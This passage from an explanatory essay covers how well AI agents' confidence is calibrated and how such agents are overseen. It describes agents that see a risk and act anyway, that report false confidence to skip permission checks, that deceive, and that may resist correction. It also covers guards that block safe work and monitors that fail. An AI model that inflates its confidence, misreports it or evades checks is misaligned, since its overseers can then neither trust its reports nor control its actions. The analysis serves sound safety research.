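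An agent can also know the risk and not be deterred by it. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI pursuing a goal may realise that a step goes against our wishes "and simply not care". In a milder case, the SaliTrap models noticed the flaw in a plan and helped with it anyway. A company can respond by having separate software make the decision by comparing the probability with the company's own threshold, so the agent's appetite for risk no longer matters. But if the probability comes from the agent, the software still depends on the agent reporting it honestly.

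An agent may report a different level of confidence from the one it acts on. Suppose an agent says it is 90% sure and then deletes a folder for which the company's threshold is 99%. It may actually be 99.5% sure and agree with the company about the stakes. Or it may be 90% sure and treat a mistake as only five times as bad as a success is good, which makes its own threshold 83%. Testers can't tell which is true from a single deletion. They can learn more by changing the evidence and the stakes separately and watching what the agent does. They can also get a second estimate from a probe or another model, though both work less well on unfamiliar tasks.

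Safety also depends on what the probability refers to. Bengio and colleagues point out that calibrated prediction doesn't prevent deception, because a model trained on human writing learns to predict what people would say, whether or not it is true. Suppose 90% of employees would write "safe to delete" about folders like backup_old, but half of those folders are in use. A model that gives the sentence a 90% probability is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of text, but anyone who reads the 90% as the chance that deletion is safe will be badly misled. The remedy is to check the model's probabilities against whether the folders were in use.

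If a confidence score determines what an agent may do, training can reward inflating the score. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a (probably fictional) factory that had a quota for the number of nails and produced masses of tiny, useless ones.

A reward for honest confidence may be too weak to prevent this. Suppose an agent may delete without asking if its confidence is above 0.998, and each question lowers its reward by 0.2. Training also subtracts the Brier score. If the agent is 95% sure and claims 99.9%, its average penalty rises by only

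(0.999 − 0.95)² = 0.0024

which is about 80 times smaller than the 0.2 it saves. Exaggerating pays unless training also penalises wrong deletions, and those may not come to light for months. Making the Brier penalty 80 times larger would bring back the problem of rewarding deliberately wrong answers. It is safer to keep the permission to skip questions out of the reward altogether, have a separate system produce the score, and audit random cases. Nobody seems to have measured how far training against such a threshold distorts an agent's confidence, so the problem could be large or small.

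Too much doubt is also harmful. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) warns that a guard that stops every unsafe output could still create risk by blocking safe ones. It also proves that, for a model that can produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. No such algorithm exists for some rules, so any guard enforcing them will sometimes allow a forbidden output or block a permitted one.

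The full disk is a simple case of harm from delay. Earlier, leaving backup_old alone counted as zero. Suppose instead that the disk will fill up overnight and stop the server, at a loss of 20. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99 from a wrong deletion, the agent should now delete above

(99 − 20) / (99 + 1) = 0.79

instead of 0.99. An agent that ignores the cost of waiting would be too cautious here, even with a perfectly calibrated probability. A better option may be to move the folder to another machine, which frees the space without losing anything.

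### Combining the evidence outside the model

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, argue that the software around a model should handle the probabilities, because language models don't reliably follow Bayes' rule themselves. The software keeps a probability for whatever matters to the decision, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. It treats each message from a model or tool as evidence, and pays for another check only if the expected benefit is greater than the cost. For a yes-or-no question, their update rule amounts to

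new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^*α*

where *α* is a weight for how far to trust the source.

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1 and a reviewing model approves the code, with a likelihood ratio of 9. If the software asks the same model three times and counts each approval in full, the odds become 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If the approvals are copies of one judgement, *α* should be 1/3. The odds are then 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, as they would be after a single approval.

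This arrangement would help with an agent that knows a risk and accepts it, because the agent no longer decides whether to act. The proposal discusses several doubts about whether it is feasible. The most serious is that somebody has to turn free text into a likelihood ratio, which may be as hard as the original problem. The proposal's answer is that the software can learn to do this from past messages with known outcomes, and correct itself as more outcomes arrive. Calculating the exact value of every possible check would take too much computation, so the proposal suggests looking one step ahead or training a model to estimate it.

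Another objection is that ordinary prompts and fixed workflows already work well, at least on short tasks where mistakes are easy to fix. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that such systems do worse without a probability layer. They expect the need for one to grow as tasks get longer, stakes rise and sources of evidence overlap. That is plausible, but their paper offers design sketches and no experiment comparing the two approaches. They also want benchmarks that deliberately vary the tasks, the reliability of the tools and the overlap between sources, so that overconfidence isn't missed when the average result is good.

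The trust weights seem to be the weak point for safety. One suggested formula sets them from each source's record of accuracy, but two accurate sources can still make the same mistakes. The paper lists overlapping evidence as an open research problem. An agent that is honest until lying would benefit it would also keep its high weight until it lied.

### Whether other research matters more

Some people who work on AI risk think calibration is a minor problem. They argue that any AI capable enough to threaten humanity would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct it. In their view, experience tends to correct overconfidence but not bad goals, and companies already have reasons to fix overconfidence because it makes a system worse at most jobs. They think researchers should instead work on alignment, deception and the control of untrusted agents.

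Others reply that a less capable AI could do lasting damage first. For example, it might help build a more powerful successor while wrongly sure that the successor was safe. It couldn't learn from small mistakes there, because the first clear feedback might come too late. Training may also create overconfidence by rewarding every step of a successful run, including the lucky guesses. Monitors need calibration too, because one that doesn't recognize an unfamiliar situation may confidently approve something dangerous.

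The argument from self-correction seems right for work with quick, clear outcomes, but weaker for other work. Companies don't always fix overconfidence, as GPT-6.2 Astra's high rate of guessing shows. How much calibration matters depends on the agent. Better calibration may prevent more damage than anything else if the agent tidies servers and mostly does harm through honest mistakes, but other work is more urgent if the agent would break into a stranger's system even after admitting the system might be real.

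### What a reviewer can conclude

| Test result | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Low ECE on ordinary tasks | Average confidence matches the success rate on tasks like these | That the agent can tell which runs will fail, or is calibrated on severe or unfamiliar tasks |
| High AUROC | Successes tend to get higher scores than failures | That a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance, or that the agent can tell good and bad attempts at the same task apart |
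| 1,500 independent clean cases at a confidence above 0.998 | A threshold of 0.998 for this configuration and kind of action | The same threshold after an update, or against an attacker |
| High scores for using cues and resisting distractors | The agent separates useful information from harmless irrelevant requests | That it resists malicious instructions, or weighs ambiguous evidence correctly |
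| The agent asks when a request is ambiguous | It notices this kind of ambiguity | That it will ask when it is wrongly certain |
| The agent admits a risk when questioned | It can recognise the evidence | That it would have stopped |
| The agent's actions change when testers edit the evidence | That evidence influences its actions in this situation | That it would do so later in a long run, or when the agent doesn't suspect a test |
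| The agent lets a tester stop it | It accepted correction in this case | That it would do so when very confident, or when it thinks the person is mistaken |
| A guard blocks every harmful action in a test | The guard recognises these actions | That it recognises new ones, or lets necessary work through |
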